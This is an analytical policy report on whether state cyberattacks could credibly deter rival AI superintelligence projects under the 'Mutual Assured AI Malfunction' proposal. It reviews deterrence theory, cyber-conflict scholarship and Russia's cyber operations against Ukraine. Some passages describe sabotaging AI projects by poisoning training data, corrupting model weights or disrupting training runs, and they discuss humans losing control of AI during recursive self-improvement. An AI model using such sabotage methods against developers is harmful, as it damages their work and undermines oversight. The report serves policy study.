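# How much damage state cyberattacks do in war, and whether threatening them could deter AI projects

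## The proposal to restrain AI projects by threatening sabotage

Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM) is a proposal for keeping the peace between states that compete to build very powerful AI. Each state would threaten to sabotage any rival project that came close to AI dominance, and the threat is meant to discourage such projects. The sabotage would begin with spying and hacking, and move to missiles only if hacking failed. Whether the threat works therefore depends largely on how much harm hacking can do. States have attacked each other's computers in wartime for nearly two decades, but those attacks have rarely done severe, lasting damage to their intended targets.

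### Cyber operations and kinetic attacks

A cyber operation is any action that a state, or a group working for it, takes through computer networks. The Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2024) gives the official American definition, which is any use of cyberspace capabilities whose main purpose is to achieve objectives in or through cyberspace. Both definitions cover everything from reading a minister's email to wrecking a turbine, so it helps to sort operations by their effect.

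Spying copies information and leaves the system running. A disruptive attack stops a system from working until someone restores it, as when attackers flood a bank's website with traffic and customers cannot log in. A destructive attack erases data or breaks equipment, and the victim has to rebuild or replace something. To break equipment, attackers usually have to take over an industrial control system, the computers that run physical machinery such as substations, pumps and cooling plant. The 2018 edition of *JP 3-12*, the US military's doctrine for cyberspace operations, says that cyberattacks often involve little or no physical destruction. It adds that tampering with computers that control physical processes can set off a cascade of effects outside the network.

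Grant notes in *Detect, Deny, Degrade, Disrupt, Destroy, Deceive* that military doctrine treats exploitation, which includes spying, as separate from attack. In practice, both begin with a break-in, and an intruder who can read files may also be able to damage them. Under *JP 3-12*, exploitation also includes gaining access to an enemy's network to prepare for later actions. A defender who finds the intruder may not be able to tell whether the break-in was meant for exploitation or attack.

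A kinetic attack uses physical force, such as a missile, bomb or drone.

### How deterrence works

Deterring a state means persuading it in advance that some action is not worth taking. *Grand Strategy* (McCallion, 2025), an explainer for the think tank Defense Priorities, distinguishes this from compellence, which means forcing a state to do something it would not otherwise do. By that distinction, warning a state not to start an AI project is deterrence, but demanding that it shut down a running one is compellence.

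Deterrence by denial works by making the action likely to fail. In ordinary warfare, that can mean keeping enough forces near a border that an invader cannot expect to take the ground. Deterrence by punishment threatens a response, such as sanctions or retaliatory air strikes, that would leave the aggressor worse off even if the action succeeded. According to *What Deters and Why*, a 2018 RAND Corporation study, some classic theorists consider denial inherently more persuasive. A would-be aggressor can see the forces in its way, but it has to guess whether the other side intends to punish it. Carrying out a punishment also risks further escalation.

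Neither kind works unless the target finds the threat credible, which requires both capability and will. McCallion illustrates this with two replies to a man with a gun, "you don't have the guts", which doubts his will, and "you can't shoot straight", which doubts his capability. The target also needs some assurance that it will be safe if it complies, because a state that expects an attack whatever it does has no reason to hold back. The strategist Thomas Schelling argued that "One more step and I'll shoot" deters only if it carries the implied promise "And if you stop I won't".

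Deterrence depends on how the target perceives the threat. *What Deters and Why* presents this as the main lesson of three decades of research. Leaders have repeatedly ignored strong evidence of the risks, and Japan's decision for war in 1941 is the standard example. The study also distinguishes general deterrence, the routine work of discouraging a state that has no pressing wish to act, from the much harder task of immediate deterrence, which is holding back a state with urgent reasons to act.

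In the best-known case of deterrence, mutual assured destruction, the United States and the Soviet Union could each suffer a surprise nuclear attack and still destroy the other, so neither could gain by striking first. MAIM is named after mutual assured destruction but works differently.

### Mutual Assured AI Malfunction

*Superintelligence Strategy* set out the proposal in March 2025. The paper was written by Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety, Eric Schmidt, the former Google chief executive, and Alexandr Wang, then head of the data company Scale AI. It defines superintelligence as AI vastly better than humans at nearly all cognitive tasks. They present Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM) partly as a description, since they think the leading AI powers are already in this position, and partly as a policy for making that position safer.

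The argument starts from what a state could do if it alone had such a system. In *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option* (2025), a later restatement of the proposal, Hendrycks and Khoja expect superhuman AI scientists and engineers to produce new weapons faster than any rival could answer them. These might include missile defences that could neutralise other countries' nuclear forces. A rival could not rely on promises of restraint. In their example, Russia would not be reassured by American promises that the system was for peaceful use.

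Hendrycks and Khoja argue that the United States or China could come to dominate the other even though they are only months apart in AI. A small lead could grow very quickly, they say, through an "intelligence recursion", in which AI systems carry out AI research entirely on their own and each generation builds the next. They cite projections that a recursion would take months to years to reach superintelligence. They also think humans would be most likely to lose control of AI during a recursion, because people would supervise very little of the work. Loss of control would threaten everyone, including the developer's allies. A rival therefore has reason for alarm whether the project succeeds or goes wrong, and Hendrycks and Khoja conclude that states would treat a unilateral bid for superintelligence as an imminent threat to their existence.

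Hendrycks and Khoja also think states have the means to act. Frontier AI needs billions of dollars' worth of hardware, in data centres so large and hot that a developer cannot easily put them underground. Security at most AI companies is lax, and the supply chains for the best chips are fragile enough for a powerful state to block them for months or years. A developer could fix these weaknesses, but doing so would slow it down in the race. Only the point about lax security concerns hacking, and from it Hendrycks and Khoja infer that well-resourced states can get at the companies' information. That claim is about spying, and it does not by itself establish that the same states could do lasting damage by hacking.

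The proposal rests on the idea that a state has less to gain from a bid for dominance if it expects its rivals to wreck it. The Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter #49* suggests that the threat of intervention alone could be enough to deter such a bid. *Refining MAIM* (2025), an essay from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), classes the core of the scheme as deterrence by denial, because the threat is to make the project fail. This is an unusual form of denial, since the state making the threat would have to attack another country's project and not just defend its own territory.

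Hendrycks and Khoja stress that nuclear deterrence rests on retaliation after an attack, while MAIM rests on preemption, which they compare to American action against Iran's nuclear programme. Under MAIM, a state sabotages a rival's project when it looks dangerous, before anyone has used it. They add that the saboteur need not be identifiable, because the risk of sabotage can itself deter. However, TIME's *The Nuclear-Level Risk of Superintelligent AI*, which presents the scheme to a general audience, calls on the United States to make clear that destabilising projects "will provoke retaliation". A preemptive cyberattack has to disable the project, whereas a retaliatory one only has to damage something the rival values.

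The proposal includes several measures meant to keep the threat of sabotage from starting a war. States would discuss which activities cross the line, with intelligence recursion as the leading candidate. They would open their projects to some inspection and build data centres away from cities, so that one could be attacked without killing many civilians. They would also avoid fortifying their projects in ways that rivals could see as a drastic escalation. Critics doubt that the lines are clear enough or the sabotage effective enough, and Hendrycks and Khoja have replied to several of them.

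### The escalation ladder

*Superintelligence Strategy* ranks the possible hostile actions on an escalation ladder. It calls both cyberattacks and air attacks on a rival's AI project "maiming attacks".

The first step is espionage, in which intelligence agencies find out what a rival is building, where, and how far along it is. This does no damage, but every later step depends on it.

The next rung is covert sabotage. A foreign service could plant or blackmail insiders to tamper with the training data, the chip factories, or a model's weights, the numbers that make up a trained AI system. Hackers could quietly interfere with a training run, the weeks or months of computation that produce a model, so that the model turns out worse than expected and nobody knows why. The paper's precedent for this rung is Stuxnet, the malicious program that damaged centrifuges in Iran's nuclear programme.

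Under the proposal, a state could turn to overt cyberattacks if secrecy proves too limiting, such as attacks on the cooling systems of data centres or on nearby power plants. The victim would know it was under attack, even if it could not prove who was responsible.

The next rung is kinetic attacks on the data centres. Delaney's *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence* also counts the energy infrastructure that AI training needs among the possible targets. The top rung is broader hostilities, in which a state threatens targets unrelated to AI or follows the existing escalation ladders for conventional and nuclear conflict. MIRI points out that at this rung the scheme changes from deterrence by denial to deterrence by punishment.

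As MIRI reads the proposal, there are two reasons for a state to escalate gradually. Its rival gets a chance to back down before things become worse, and a state that is unsure whether its milder methods work can try them before deciding whether it needs stronger ones. Hendrycks and Khoja add that a state can use a small, early act of sabotage to warn its rival that it has crossed a line and that more may follow.

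### The weight that cyberattacks carry

The proposal depends on the lower and middle rungs being effective. *Superintelligence Strategy* describes sabotaging a destabilising AI project as relatively easy, with options ranging from covert cyberattacks to possible strikes on data centres. It says leaders might contemplate kinetic attacks if other measures fail, but calls them "likely unnecessary". To avoid the need for physical force, the paper recommends that states expand their arsenal of cyberattacks for disabling AI projects. It suggests poisoning training data, corrupting weights and undermining power or cooling, and argues that attacks would be easier to hide because training runs are unpredictable even without interference. The TIME article also calls for expanded American cyberattack capabilities.

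If those claims hold, a state could restrain a rival without firing on its territory. Otherwise, it would have to threaten a more serious attack. *Against racing to AGI* (2025), a philosophical paper on competition between states over advanced AI, says that if AI projects became highly resistant to hacking and other sabotage, deterrence would rest on the threat of missiles alone, which it calls "a dangerously unstable situation". It also observes that even well-resourced states seem to struggle to cause severe, targeted damage through cyberattacks, and that active wars between capable states have produced rather few cyberattacks with a large effect.

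American policy has so far focused more on protecting American AI projects than on threatening those of rivals. *AI Security Priorities* (July 2026), a research agenda, describes the lack of a national strategy for deterring theft and sabotage of American AI as a significant gap. It proposes commitments to respond to such attacks with measures such as economic sanctions and diplomatic consequences. A state that adopted this proposal and also threatened to sabotage rivals' AI projects would be threatening the same kind of attack it promised to punish.

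### What a cyberattack must do to replace a missile

A threat of cyberattack can replace a threat of kinetic attack only if the cyberattack could achieve the same result and the rival knows it. That requires seven things.

1. It must reach the chosen target. The attacker has to get into the systems of one particular AI project, which may be among the best defended in the country. Breaking into some easier victim does not help.

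2. It must do severe damage. The harm has to be large compared with what the rival hopes to gain, and in this case the rival may be hoping for lasting dominance. A nuisance that costs a developer a few days would not change its plans.

3. It must spare others. Malicious code can spread beyond its target, and an attack on a power plant may black out a hospital along with a data centre. Harm to bystanders, especially in third countries, raises the political cost of the attack and the risk of escalation.

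4. It must arrive when needed. A state has to be able to strike in the period between discovering a dangerous project and its completion, which could be short. *JP 3-12* warns that attackers may lose their access to a network at any time if its owner changes the configuration.

5. Its effects must last. AI developers save checkpoints, copies of a model partway through training from which they can restart the run. Damage that engineers can undo from a backup delays a project without stopping it.

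6. It must be repeatable. A determined rival will rebuild, and the attacker may have to strike again after the first attack has shown the defenders where they were weak. Cyber tools also age. *JP 3-12* notes that software held in reserve may need periodic retesting to confirm that it still works.

7. The rival must believe in it beforehand. An attack that nobody expected may wreck a project, but it cannot have deterred anyone from starting it. A state can parade its missiles. It cannot so easily show off a way into a rival's network, because cyber operations may fail if the other side discovers them early.

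A cyberattack that falls short on some of these points may still be worth making. It could delay the project by a few weeks, collect intelligence for an air strike, or signal displeasure at low risk. But a rival that expects nothing worse than a delay has much less reason to hold back, and a state set on stopping the project would still need a kinetic threat to fall back on.

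## Theories of why cyberattacks do less damage than weapons

In the 1990s, many strategists expected cyberattacks to decide wars. John Arquilla and David Ronfeldt predicted in "Cyberwar Is Coming!" (1993) that information would matter more in war than mass or mobility. Later writers feared a "cyber Pearl Harbor", a surprise attack through computer networks that would cripple a country. The political scientist Lennart Maschmeyer, in "The Subversive Trilemma" (2021), traces these expectations to the speed, worldwide reach and easy anonymity of computer networks.

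Maschmeyer compares this with the early excitement about bombers, which some experts thought would end conventional warfare. Bombers proved able to destroy their targets in the Second World War, and scholars have since argued mainly about whether the destruction achieved any political goal. Maschmeyer says that even the destructive power of cyberattacks remains unproven.

### The first academic doubts

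Thomas Rid's *Cyber War Will Not Take Place*, an article in 2012 and a book in 2013, took its definition of war from the Prussian theorist Carl von Clausewitz. Under this definition, an act of war must be violent, be a means of forcing an enemy to do something, and serve a political purpose. Rid found no cyberattack that met all three conditions. He classed the known cases as sabotage, espionage or subversion, all of which states practised long before they had computers.

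Part of this argument is about what the word "war" means. An attack that shut down a country's banks for a month without hurting anyone might not be war in Rid's sense, but the threat of it could still frighten a government.

Erik Gartzke's "The Myth of Cyberwar" (2013) argues that cyberattacks are useful mainly when a state has armed forces ready to exploit the confusion, because damage done through a network is usually temporary. A state that disables its enemy's radar but sends no aircraft gains little, since the radar will soon work again. Gartzke concluded that cyberattacks therefore tend to add to the power of states that are already strong. This suggests that hacking is a poor substitute for force, though this limitation matters less where delay is valuable in itself, as it might be in a close technological race.

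### Why hackers have to choose between speed, intensity and control

Rid and Gartzke were mostly concerned with what cyberattacks are for. Maschmeyer looks at how they work, and argues that they are a form of subversion, in which the attacker secretly gets inside a system and turns it against its owner. A spy might take a job at a factory, damage the machinery and make it look like an accident, and a hacker does much the same through code.

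*The Subversive Trilemma in Cyber Conflict and Beyond* (Maschmeyer, 2022) explains how weapons differ from cyberattacks. The laws of physics set a bomb's destructive power, so planners can calculate its likely effect on a given type of target. The attacker controls the bomb until it explodes, and it will still explode if the enemy knows it is coming. But hackers depend on access to their victim's machines, and a victim that notices them can delete their code and close the security gap they used.

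An invented example shows what the work involves. A state wants to stop the cooling plant at one data centre in a rival country.

Suppose a state's hackers want to sabotage a set of pumps. They first have to find a flaw that the system's designers and users have missed. A spy can force a door or blackmail a clerk, but hackers cannot use force on a program that rejects their commands. They learn which controllers run the pumps and study how those controllers work, which can take months. Eventually they find a mistake in the software that a maintenance firm uses to log in from outside.

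The attackers then use the flaw to get in and move from the maintenance software to the controllers. They can affect only what computers control, so if the emergency pumps have hand-operated valves, they cannot use code to close those valves.

Next, the attackers have to stay hidden while they learn how the plant runs. Finally, they have to make it malfunction in the way they want, for instance by stopping the pumps while the operators' screens show normal temperatures. The plant may not respond as they expect, because a safety device they never noticed could start a spare pump.

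Maschmeyer judges such an operation by its speed, intensity and control. Speed is how soon the operation takes effect after work on it starts. Intensity combines how badly each target suffers with how many targets there are. Control is the hackers' hold on the system and their ability to determine what happens as a result. Maschmeyer claims that an attacker who gains in any one of these tends to lose some of the other two, which he calls the "subversive trilemma". The government in the example could try to improve any of the three.

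A government in a hurry might want the pumps stopped within six weeks. Its hackers then have no time to buy controllers like the ones that run the pumps and practise on them. They try a public flaw and hope that the maintenance firm has not fixed it, which makes them more likely to be spotted. They may stop one pump, but they do not know whether a spare will take over. The government gets its attack sooner, but the effect is probably smaller and much less certain.

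The government might instead want to stop the cooling at twenty data centres on the same day. Since the sites use different equipment, the hackers would need to find more flaws, which takes more time. They could write code that copies itself from machine to machine, but each newly infected machine gives the defenders another chance to find it, and the code might also spread to a hospital that uses the same pumps. Self-copying programs have been hard to control since the early internet. The Morris Worm of 1988 was meant to map the network harmlessly, but it spread so aggressively that it disrupted computers across it.

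If the government cares most about control, it might want to stop the pumps in one hall at a set hour without affecting anyone else. The hackers then need a replica of the plant to test their code, and the code must check that it is in the right place before it acts. The preparation could take years, and the owner may be able to manage without that hall.

According to Maschmeyer, the more hackers pursue any two of speed, intensity and control, the more they lose of the third. Attacks that are both fast and intense will probably fail or do unintended harm. Fast, well-controlled attacks will be too weak to matter much. Intense, well-controlled attacks have the best chance of a major result, but they take so long to prepare that they are mostly useless in an urgent crisis, and defenders have longer to discover them. He allows for rare exceptions in which the hackers are both extremely skilled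 and extremely lucky.

If Maschmeyer is right, a cyberattack can seldom match a missile in severity, precision and timing all at once.

### Objections to the trilemma

Jason Healey, a scholar of cyber conflict who has worked on it in the White House, accepts that the trade-offs are real but doubts that they are unique to subversion. In *Cyber Operations and Maschmeyer's "Subversion Trilemma"* (2022), he points out that American bomber commanders in the Second World War also had to balance speed, scale and control. Maschmeyer replies that better planning may improve a raid but does not change the power of the bombs. His reply is a good reason to think that hackers face harsher trade-offs than air forces do, but it does not show that air forces face none.

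Healey also thinks Maschmeyer pays too little attention to attacks that reach many victims through one shared weakness. When Russian spies tampered with software from the company SolarWinds, they gained access to 18,000 organisations and exploited more than a hundred of them. Maschmeyer answers that reaching more victims raises the risk of losing control, and that mass disruption often serves no clear goal. He adds that SolarWinds was espionage, while his theory is about operations that interfere with their targets. Even so, the case suggests that attackers can use a shared supplier to reach one carefully chosen target.

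The hardest of Healey's objections to settle is that states may have been holding back. Most of the evidence comes from times when states were unwilling to take great risks, and a government that feared for its survival might try for much worse effects. Maschmeyer answers that wanting a more intense attack does not remove the trade-offs, which become sharper the more intense the attack is meant to be.

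Maschmeyer has since described ways to loosen the constraints. Hackers who bribe or blackmail an employee for a password can skip much of the search for a flaw, and a group that attacks the same kind of equipment for years gets faster at it. In Maschmeyer's *Cyber Conflict and Subversion in the Russia-Ukraine War* (2024), the trade-offs hold only under a given set of circumstances, including the hackers' current level of skill. This condition is sensible, but it makes the theory harder to disprove, since someone could always attribute a fast, severe and precise attack to improved skill or inside help. A fair test would compare operations by the same group at about the same time. A state with years to prepare and insiders to recruit may face much looser limits than the word "trilemma" suggests.

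Another possible reason cyberattacks do less damage than weapons is that human hackers can only do so much work. *The End of the Gray Zone?* (Bahrami, Chang and colleagues, 2026) argues for this explanation and concludes that AI will remove the limit.

### Why cyberattacks are hard to threaten

Neuman and Poznansky (2016) explain in *Swaggering in Cyberspace* why a state cannot show off its hacking tools as it can its missiles. If a state threatens to open a particular dam's floodgates by hacking, the owner will remove the threat by strengthening the system or disconnecting it from the internet. A vague threat gives less away, but it leaves the target to guess how much harm the attacker could do.

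Neuman and Poznansky suggest a way round this. The threatening state could privately tell its rival about one unknown flaw in the rival's systems, giving up the chance to use it. The rival would learn something about the skill behind the state's remaining tools and see that the state was willing to sacrifice something valuable. The choice of flaw could also show how seriously the state took the dispute.

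Warning a rival by revealing a flaw would work only for a state with plenty of tools to spare. The rival might misread the message, and by fixing the flaw it might block several other attacks that used the same way in. The flaw proves only that the attacker had one way in, so the rival still has to guess whether there are others.

A routine software update can make a hacking tool useless, even if the tool has stayed secret. General Paul Nakasone, then head of US Cyber Command, said that guided bombs stay usable for five, ten or fifteen years, but "our capabilities rarely last 6 months, let alone 6 years" (quoted in Borghard and Lonergan 2019, *Cyber Operations as Imperfect Tools of Escalation*).

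Cyberattack tools are also hard to reuse. An air force can drop the same type of bomb on a hangar or a factory, but code written for one system may not work on another that runs a slightly different version of the same software. Important targets such as power grids often run customised equipment that few outsiders understand. Borghard and Lonergan cite an estimate that gathering intelligence on a target may take 100 times as much time and resources as the attack itself. A state can prepare by breaking into likely targets years ahead, but it then has to keep its access undetected. During a crisis, it may be able to hack only the least important targets.

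The results of cyberattacks are also hard to predict and measure. The Defense Science Board, a panel that advises the Pentagon, wrote in 2017 that nobody can store cyber weapons "with confidence that they will work when needed". Bahrami and colleagues, who quote this, add that militaries have no accepted way to measure what an attack achieved. They note that a six-hour power cut counts as "disruption" and a wrecked substation as "damage", although both do real harm.

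In 2018 the board set out what any strategic capability needs. It should have a noticeable and preferably lasting effect on the target's equipment, efficiency or will. Its owner should be able to ready it within a reasonable time of needing it, and regenerate it fast enough to support a campaign as well as a single strike. A stock of guided bombs meets this standard fairly easily. A hacking tool may fall short on each point, since the victim can often repair the damage, the attackers have to prepare for each target, and using the tool helps defenders block it. The board still urged the Pentagon to turn cyber into a strategic capability.

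### Whether cyberattacks can force a state to give way

Coercion means using threats or harm to change what another state does, and it includes both deterrence and compellence. Borghard and Lonergan argue that a basic difficulty with using cyberattacks for coercion is that they seldom do enough harm. Their example is a long blackout, a common worst-case scenario. Hurricane Sandy left more than 8.5 million Americans without power in 2012, many for weeks, and about 50 people died because of the extended outages. A cyberattack on that scale might kill a similar number, which they consider minor compared with the toll of even limited military operations.

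Economic damage matters as well as deaths, and Borghard and Lonergan acknowledge that cyberattacks have caused billions of dollars of it. But they note that the victims have usually recovered fairly quickly, and that no state has treated even the most expensive attacks as acts of war. An AI developer threatened with sabotage would presumably care most about how many months it would lose.

Bahrami and colleagues list six ways a state might use cyberattacks to coerce an enemy: wearing it down, making its plans fail, cutting off its leaders, intimidating it, punishing it, or raising the risk of worse harm later. They report that most of these are ineffective when a state uses cyberattacks alone.

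Weapons do not have a good record of coercion either. *Are We Asking Too Much of Cyber?* (Lonergan and Poznansky, 2023) gives the examples of Germany's bombing of London and the Vietnam War, which the United States lost despite dropping millions of tons of bombs. Successful coercion needs a clear demand and threatened harm that outweighs what the target hopes to gain, as well as credibility and reassurance. Hackers' need for secrecy makes it harder to spell out a threat and to make it credible.

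Lonergan and Poznansky also suggest that choosing cyberattacks can itself weaken a threat. Leaders often turn to imperfect tools because using better ones would mean spending too much money or losing too many lives or too much political support. If the target realises this, it has reason to doubt that the leaders would go any further. This is a problem for a plan in which states try hacking first and missiles later, because starting with hacking may suggest that they are unwilling to use missiles.

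According to Columbia SIPA's *Professor Erica Lonergan Awarded the 2025 Amos Perlmutter Prize* (2026), Lonergan's later research found that many American practitioners remain optimistic about cyber coercion and tend to overestimate what adversaries could achieve with it.

### Cyber persistence theory

In *Cyber Persistence Theory* (2022), Michael Fischerkeller, Emily Goldman and Richard Harknett argue that coercion is the wrong test. They say computer networks keep rival states in constant contact and new weaknesses keep appearing on every side, so a state can gain by exploiting those weaknesses again and again without its rival agreeing to anything. For example, a state that steals the designs for a jet engine has them whether or not the victim gives in.

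On this view, hundreds of operations over a decade could alter the balance of power, even though any one of them may look trivial. Harknett and Smeets, in *Cyber campaigns and strategic outcomes*, therefore study campaigns of linked operations and reject the assumption that strategy is always about coercion. American policy moved in a similar direction in 2018, when the Pentagon adopted "defending forward", which means disrupting hostile hacking at its source, before it reaches American networks.

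Fischerkeller is no more hopeful about cyber deterrence than the sceptics. In Lonergan's (2022) summary, deterrence faces "insurmountable hurdles" because states are in constant contact, and they should run cyber operations continuously instead of relying on deterrence. Over time, they may reach an unspoken understanding about what is acceptable, which Fischerkeller calls "agreed competition". This might stop rivals from going too far, but only after a long period of hacking each other.

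Maschmeyer (2023), in *A new and better quiet option?*, distinguishes three strategies of subversion: manipulating a government, overthrowing it and gradually eroding its strength. He finds that cyber operations can carry out only erosion. He and the persistence theorists disagree mainly about how much such operations achieve. Maschmeyer sees little evidence of large strategic gains, while Healey warns that scholars who judge attacks one at a time may miss their cumulative effect.

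For a state that wants to hold back a rival's AI project, persistence theory suggests steady interference and theft. These might slow the project or help the state catch up, but that is different from deterring the rival from starting.

### Skill and organisation

Rebecca Slayton's "What Is the Cyber Offense-Defense Balance?" (2017) argues that whether attackers or defenders have the advantage in cyberspace depends on who is attacking whom and for what purpose, and on what each side stands to gain and has to spend. The paper therefore rejects the idea of a single balance, though both optimists and pessimists often talk as if one side had a built-in advantage.

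Much of that cost depends on people and how well they work together. Software is complicated, so defenders have to track their machines, install updates and notice when something looks wrong. An organisation that does this badly is easy to attack. Attackers also need to be well organised, particularly to break physical equipment, which takes people who understand the machinery as well as hackers. Slayton calculated that Stuxnet very probably cost its makers much more than it cost Iran, but she thought both sides saw so much at stake that the expense was unlikely to have mattered much to them.

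On this account, cyberattacks' poor record against one country's defences is weak evidence of how they would do against another's. An AI company with careless security could be much easier to sabotage than a well-run power company, but attackers could lose that advantage if the AI company hired better staff and followed their advice.

### What each theory predicts

Some evidence fits more than one of these theories. A war with many cyberattacks and little lasting damage would fit the trilemma, but it would also fit Slayton's account if the defenders were good. Secrecy also makes the theories harder to test, because successful sabotage that looks like an accident may never be recorded as sabotage. The most useful evidence is therefore evidence that would be unlikely if one of the theories were true.

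| Theory | What it predicts | What would count against it |
|---|---|---|
| Decisive cyberwar | Cyberattacks can cripple a country quickly and on a large scale | Capable states at war try such attacks and achieve little |
| Rid | Cyberattacks remain forms of spying, sabotage and subversion | A state uses a deadly cyberattack to force an enemy to submit |
| Gartzke | Cyberattacks matter mainly when armed forces exploit them | A cyberattack alone brings a lasting shift in power |
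| Maschmeyer | Faster attacks are weaker or less controlled, and severe, precise ones take years | Hackers repeatedly combine speed, intensity and control without insiders or long experience of the target |
| Borghard and Lonergan | States often lack a suitable cyberattack in a crisis, and exchanges of attacks stay limited | Rivals keep up severe cyberattacks on each other's important targets throughout a crisis |
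| Cyber persistence theory | Small gains add up over long campaigns, mostly without coercion | Years of campaigning leave the balance of power unchanged |
| Slayton | Results vary with the skill and organisation of each side | Well-run and badly run defenders suffer equally from similar attackers |

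## Russian and Ukrainian cyberattacks since 2014

Russia has used hackers against Ukraine since at least 2014, the year it seized Crimea. For eight years they worked alongside covert fighters, spies and propagandists to weaken the country and stop it from moving closer to the West. Maschmeyer judges that this effort failed in its main aim. Russia then turned to open force with the full-scale invasion of February 2022. This outcome is some evidence against the view that small cyber gains add up over a long campaign.

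The invasion is also some evidence against Healey's suspicion that states have been holding back in their cyberattacks, because Russia was shelling Ukrainian cities and had little obvious reason to spare their computers.

Russian military intelligence, the GRU, has carried out most of the known destructive attacks, many of them through its Unit 74455, which security researchers call Sandworm. Almost all the public evidence comes from the victims, their allies and the security firms that help them. *Russia's Wartime Cyber Operations in Ukraine* (Bateman 2022), a Carnegie Endowment study, warns that each has reasons to slant its account. Ukraine wants to look resilient so that its partners keep helping, and technology companies want their help to look essential.

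### Two power cuts and a runaway program

On 23 December 2015, hackers cut the power to about 225,000 customers of three Ukrainian electricity distributors. They had broken in months earlier with infected email attachments and stolen staff passwords. That day, they logged in to the control systems and opened circuit breakers at dozens of substations. The security firm Dragos, which Maschmeyer quotes, concluded that malicious software let the attackers in and slowed the repairs, but that their direct use of the control system caused the blackout. Engineers drove to the substations, closed the breakers by hand and restored power within hours.

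Sandworm then automated its attacks with a new program, Industroyer, which could send commands to circuit breakers. On 17 December 2016, Industroyer switched off a transmission substation near Kyiv, and part of the capital lost power for about an hour.

These two attacks showed that hackers could cut power to a chosen place without harming anyone elsewhere. But they took months of work and caused outages similar to those a storm might cause.

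NotPetya, released in June 2017, did far more damage and was far less controlled. The attackers hid a destructive program in an update to accounting software that many Ukrainian businesses used. The program then copied itself from machine to machine and made their data unrecoverable. Bateman estimates that it hit hundreds of Ukrainian organisations and many others around the world, and caused $10 billion in economic losses. Some of the foreign victims were in international shipping.

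The attackers could choose where to release NotPetya, but they could not control how far it spread. Levite (2023), in *Integrating Cyber Into Warfighting*, leaves open whether they wanted the wider damage, did not care about it or could not prevent it. He adds that Russia faced no severe consequences, which may encourage others to be just as careless. Even so, a state that wanted to disable one foreign project without harming its own trading partners could hardly use such a weapon.

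### The opening of the invasion

About an hour before Russian troops crossed the border on 24 February 2022, GRU hackers attacked KA-SAT, a satellite internet service owned by the American company Viasat. They flooded the network with traffic, which made it hard for many modems to stay online. Meanwhile, they broke into the part of the network used to manage the modems and sent commands that overwrote the modems' memory.

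According to Viasat, several thousand customers in Ukraine and tens of thousands elsewhere in Europe lost their connection. The attack also affected wind turbines in Germany. Some modems came back quickly, but others were still offline more than two weeks later, and Viasat had to ship tens of thousands of replacements.

The Ukrainian army and police used the service, but the military effect of the hack is still in dispute. Victor Zhora, a senior Ukrainian cybersecurity official, first described "a really huge loss in communications", but later said that the army had used Viasat only as a backup and that its landlines had kept working. Bateman is not fully convinced, because commanders who defended Kyiv recalled losing their satellite links in the first days. They blamed jamming, but soldiers under fire may not have known the difference, and Bateman thinks it plausible that the hack made the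 disruption worse. Russia could benefit only if it had advancing troops who could exploit the confusion, which fits Gartzke's view of when cyberattacks are useful.

Russia also released wipers, programs that erase data. Microsoft found that they hit 22 organisations in the first week of the war, but by mid-April it saw only about one such attack a week. The wipers permanently destroyed files on hundreds of systems, yet Microsoft described the effect on the victims' operations as limited. Maschmeyer points out that none of the more than 20 wipers Russia used in the first two years spread out of control as NotPetya had. He takes this as a sign that the hackers deliberately contained them, even though that meant doing less harm.

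In March 2022, hackers attacked Ukrtelecom, Ukraine's largest landline internet provider, and its connectivity fell by about 85 per cent. Part of the drop occurred because Ukrtelecom restricted service to most of its customers to protect the connections of the army and critical infrastructure. Connectivity had largely recovered by the next day.

### Hacking the grid and bombing it

In April 2022, Sandworm tried to black out a Ukrainian region with Industroyer2, an updated version of its 2016 program. The hackers had been inside the utility's network since February or earlier. Ukraine's computer emergency team and the Slovak security firm ESET caught the attack in progress. Zhora said the hackers had planned to cut off power to 1.5 to 2 million people. An early Ukrainian document reported that nine substations had briefly gone down, but Zhora later called this a mistake and said nobody had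 lost power.

Sandworm tried again that October with a different method. Its hackers put their own commands into files that the substation control software already used, so they needed no specialised malicious program. Mandiant, the security firm that investigated, reported that the hackers had prepared the attack in only two months and had caused an unplanned power cut. But Russian missiles were hitting the grid at the same time, and Zhora told Maschmeyer that it was unclear whether the hackers or the missiles had caused the outage.

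Mandiant published its findings in November 2023, almost a year after Bateman wrote that he knew of no wartime power cut caused by hacking. Other operations may still be secret, but Bateman assumes that they are not vastly more effective than the known ones. The October attack fits this assumption, since its effect was too small to distinguish from the missile damage.

Russian missiles and drones did far more harm than the cyberattacks. On 4 November 2022, President Volodymyr Zelensky said that recent strikes had left 4.5 million Ukrainians without power. Blackouts that year lasted from hours to weeks and also stopped water supplies and telephone networks. In June 2024, Zelensky said that Russian strikes had destroyed 9 gigawatts of generating capacity, half of the country's peak consumption the previous winter.

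The cyberattacks that cut power in Ukraine in 2015 and 2016 destroyed no generating capacity. Once engineers had closed the breakers, the same power stations could supply the grid again. A turbine or large transformer wrecked by a missile has to be repaired or replaced, which can take many months, and another missile may hit before the work is finished.

Bateman made a similar comparison for other kinds of target during the first months of the invasion.

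| Target | Cyberattacks | Physical attacks and jamming |
|---|---|---|
| Troops and weapons | No publicly known disruption of military equipment | By Ukraine's count in June 2022, 10,000 soldiers, 400 tanks and 700 artillery systems lost |
| Military communications | One disruption of satellite modems, lasting days to weeks | Repeated and intense jamming, which at times seriously hindered Ukrainian forces |
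| Civilian communications | 5 outages at internet or telephone providers by 1 May 2022 | 21 such outages, a few perhaps due to wartime financial trouble |
| Other targets | About 50 organisations hit by destructive attacks by late June 2022 | 3,654 missile strikes by late June 2022, on bases, factories, ports, railways and civilian sites |

Russia put far more people and money into its missiles and guns than into its hackers, so these totals do not show which gave better value. Bateman thinks it is fair to assume that the average missile strike also helped Russia more than the average destructive cyberattack, with the Viasat hack as the only possible exception.

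### Later attacks on Ukraine

The most damaging known cyberattack of the war's second year hit Kyivstar, Ukraine's largest mobile operator. In December 2023, Sandworm wiped much of the company's core network, and millions of people lost phone service. Illia Vitiuk, a senior official in Ukraine's security service, said the hackers had been in the network since at least May and that an insider had helped them.

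Kyivstar restored service within days. Wilde (2024), in *Russia's Countervalue Cyber Approach*, describes the impact as largely symbolic and notes that, to cause an outage of a few days, the GRU risked its long-standing access to the network that carried much of Ukraine's telephone traffic. Wilde suspects that the agency needed to be seen doing something for the war effort.

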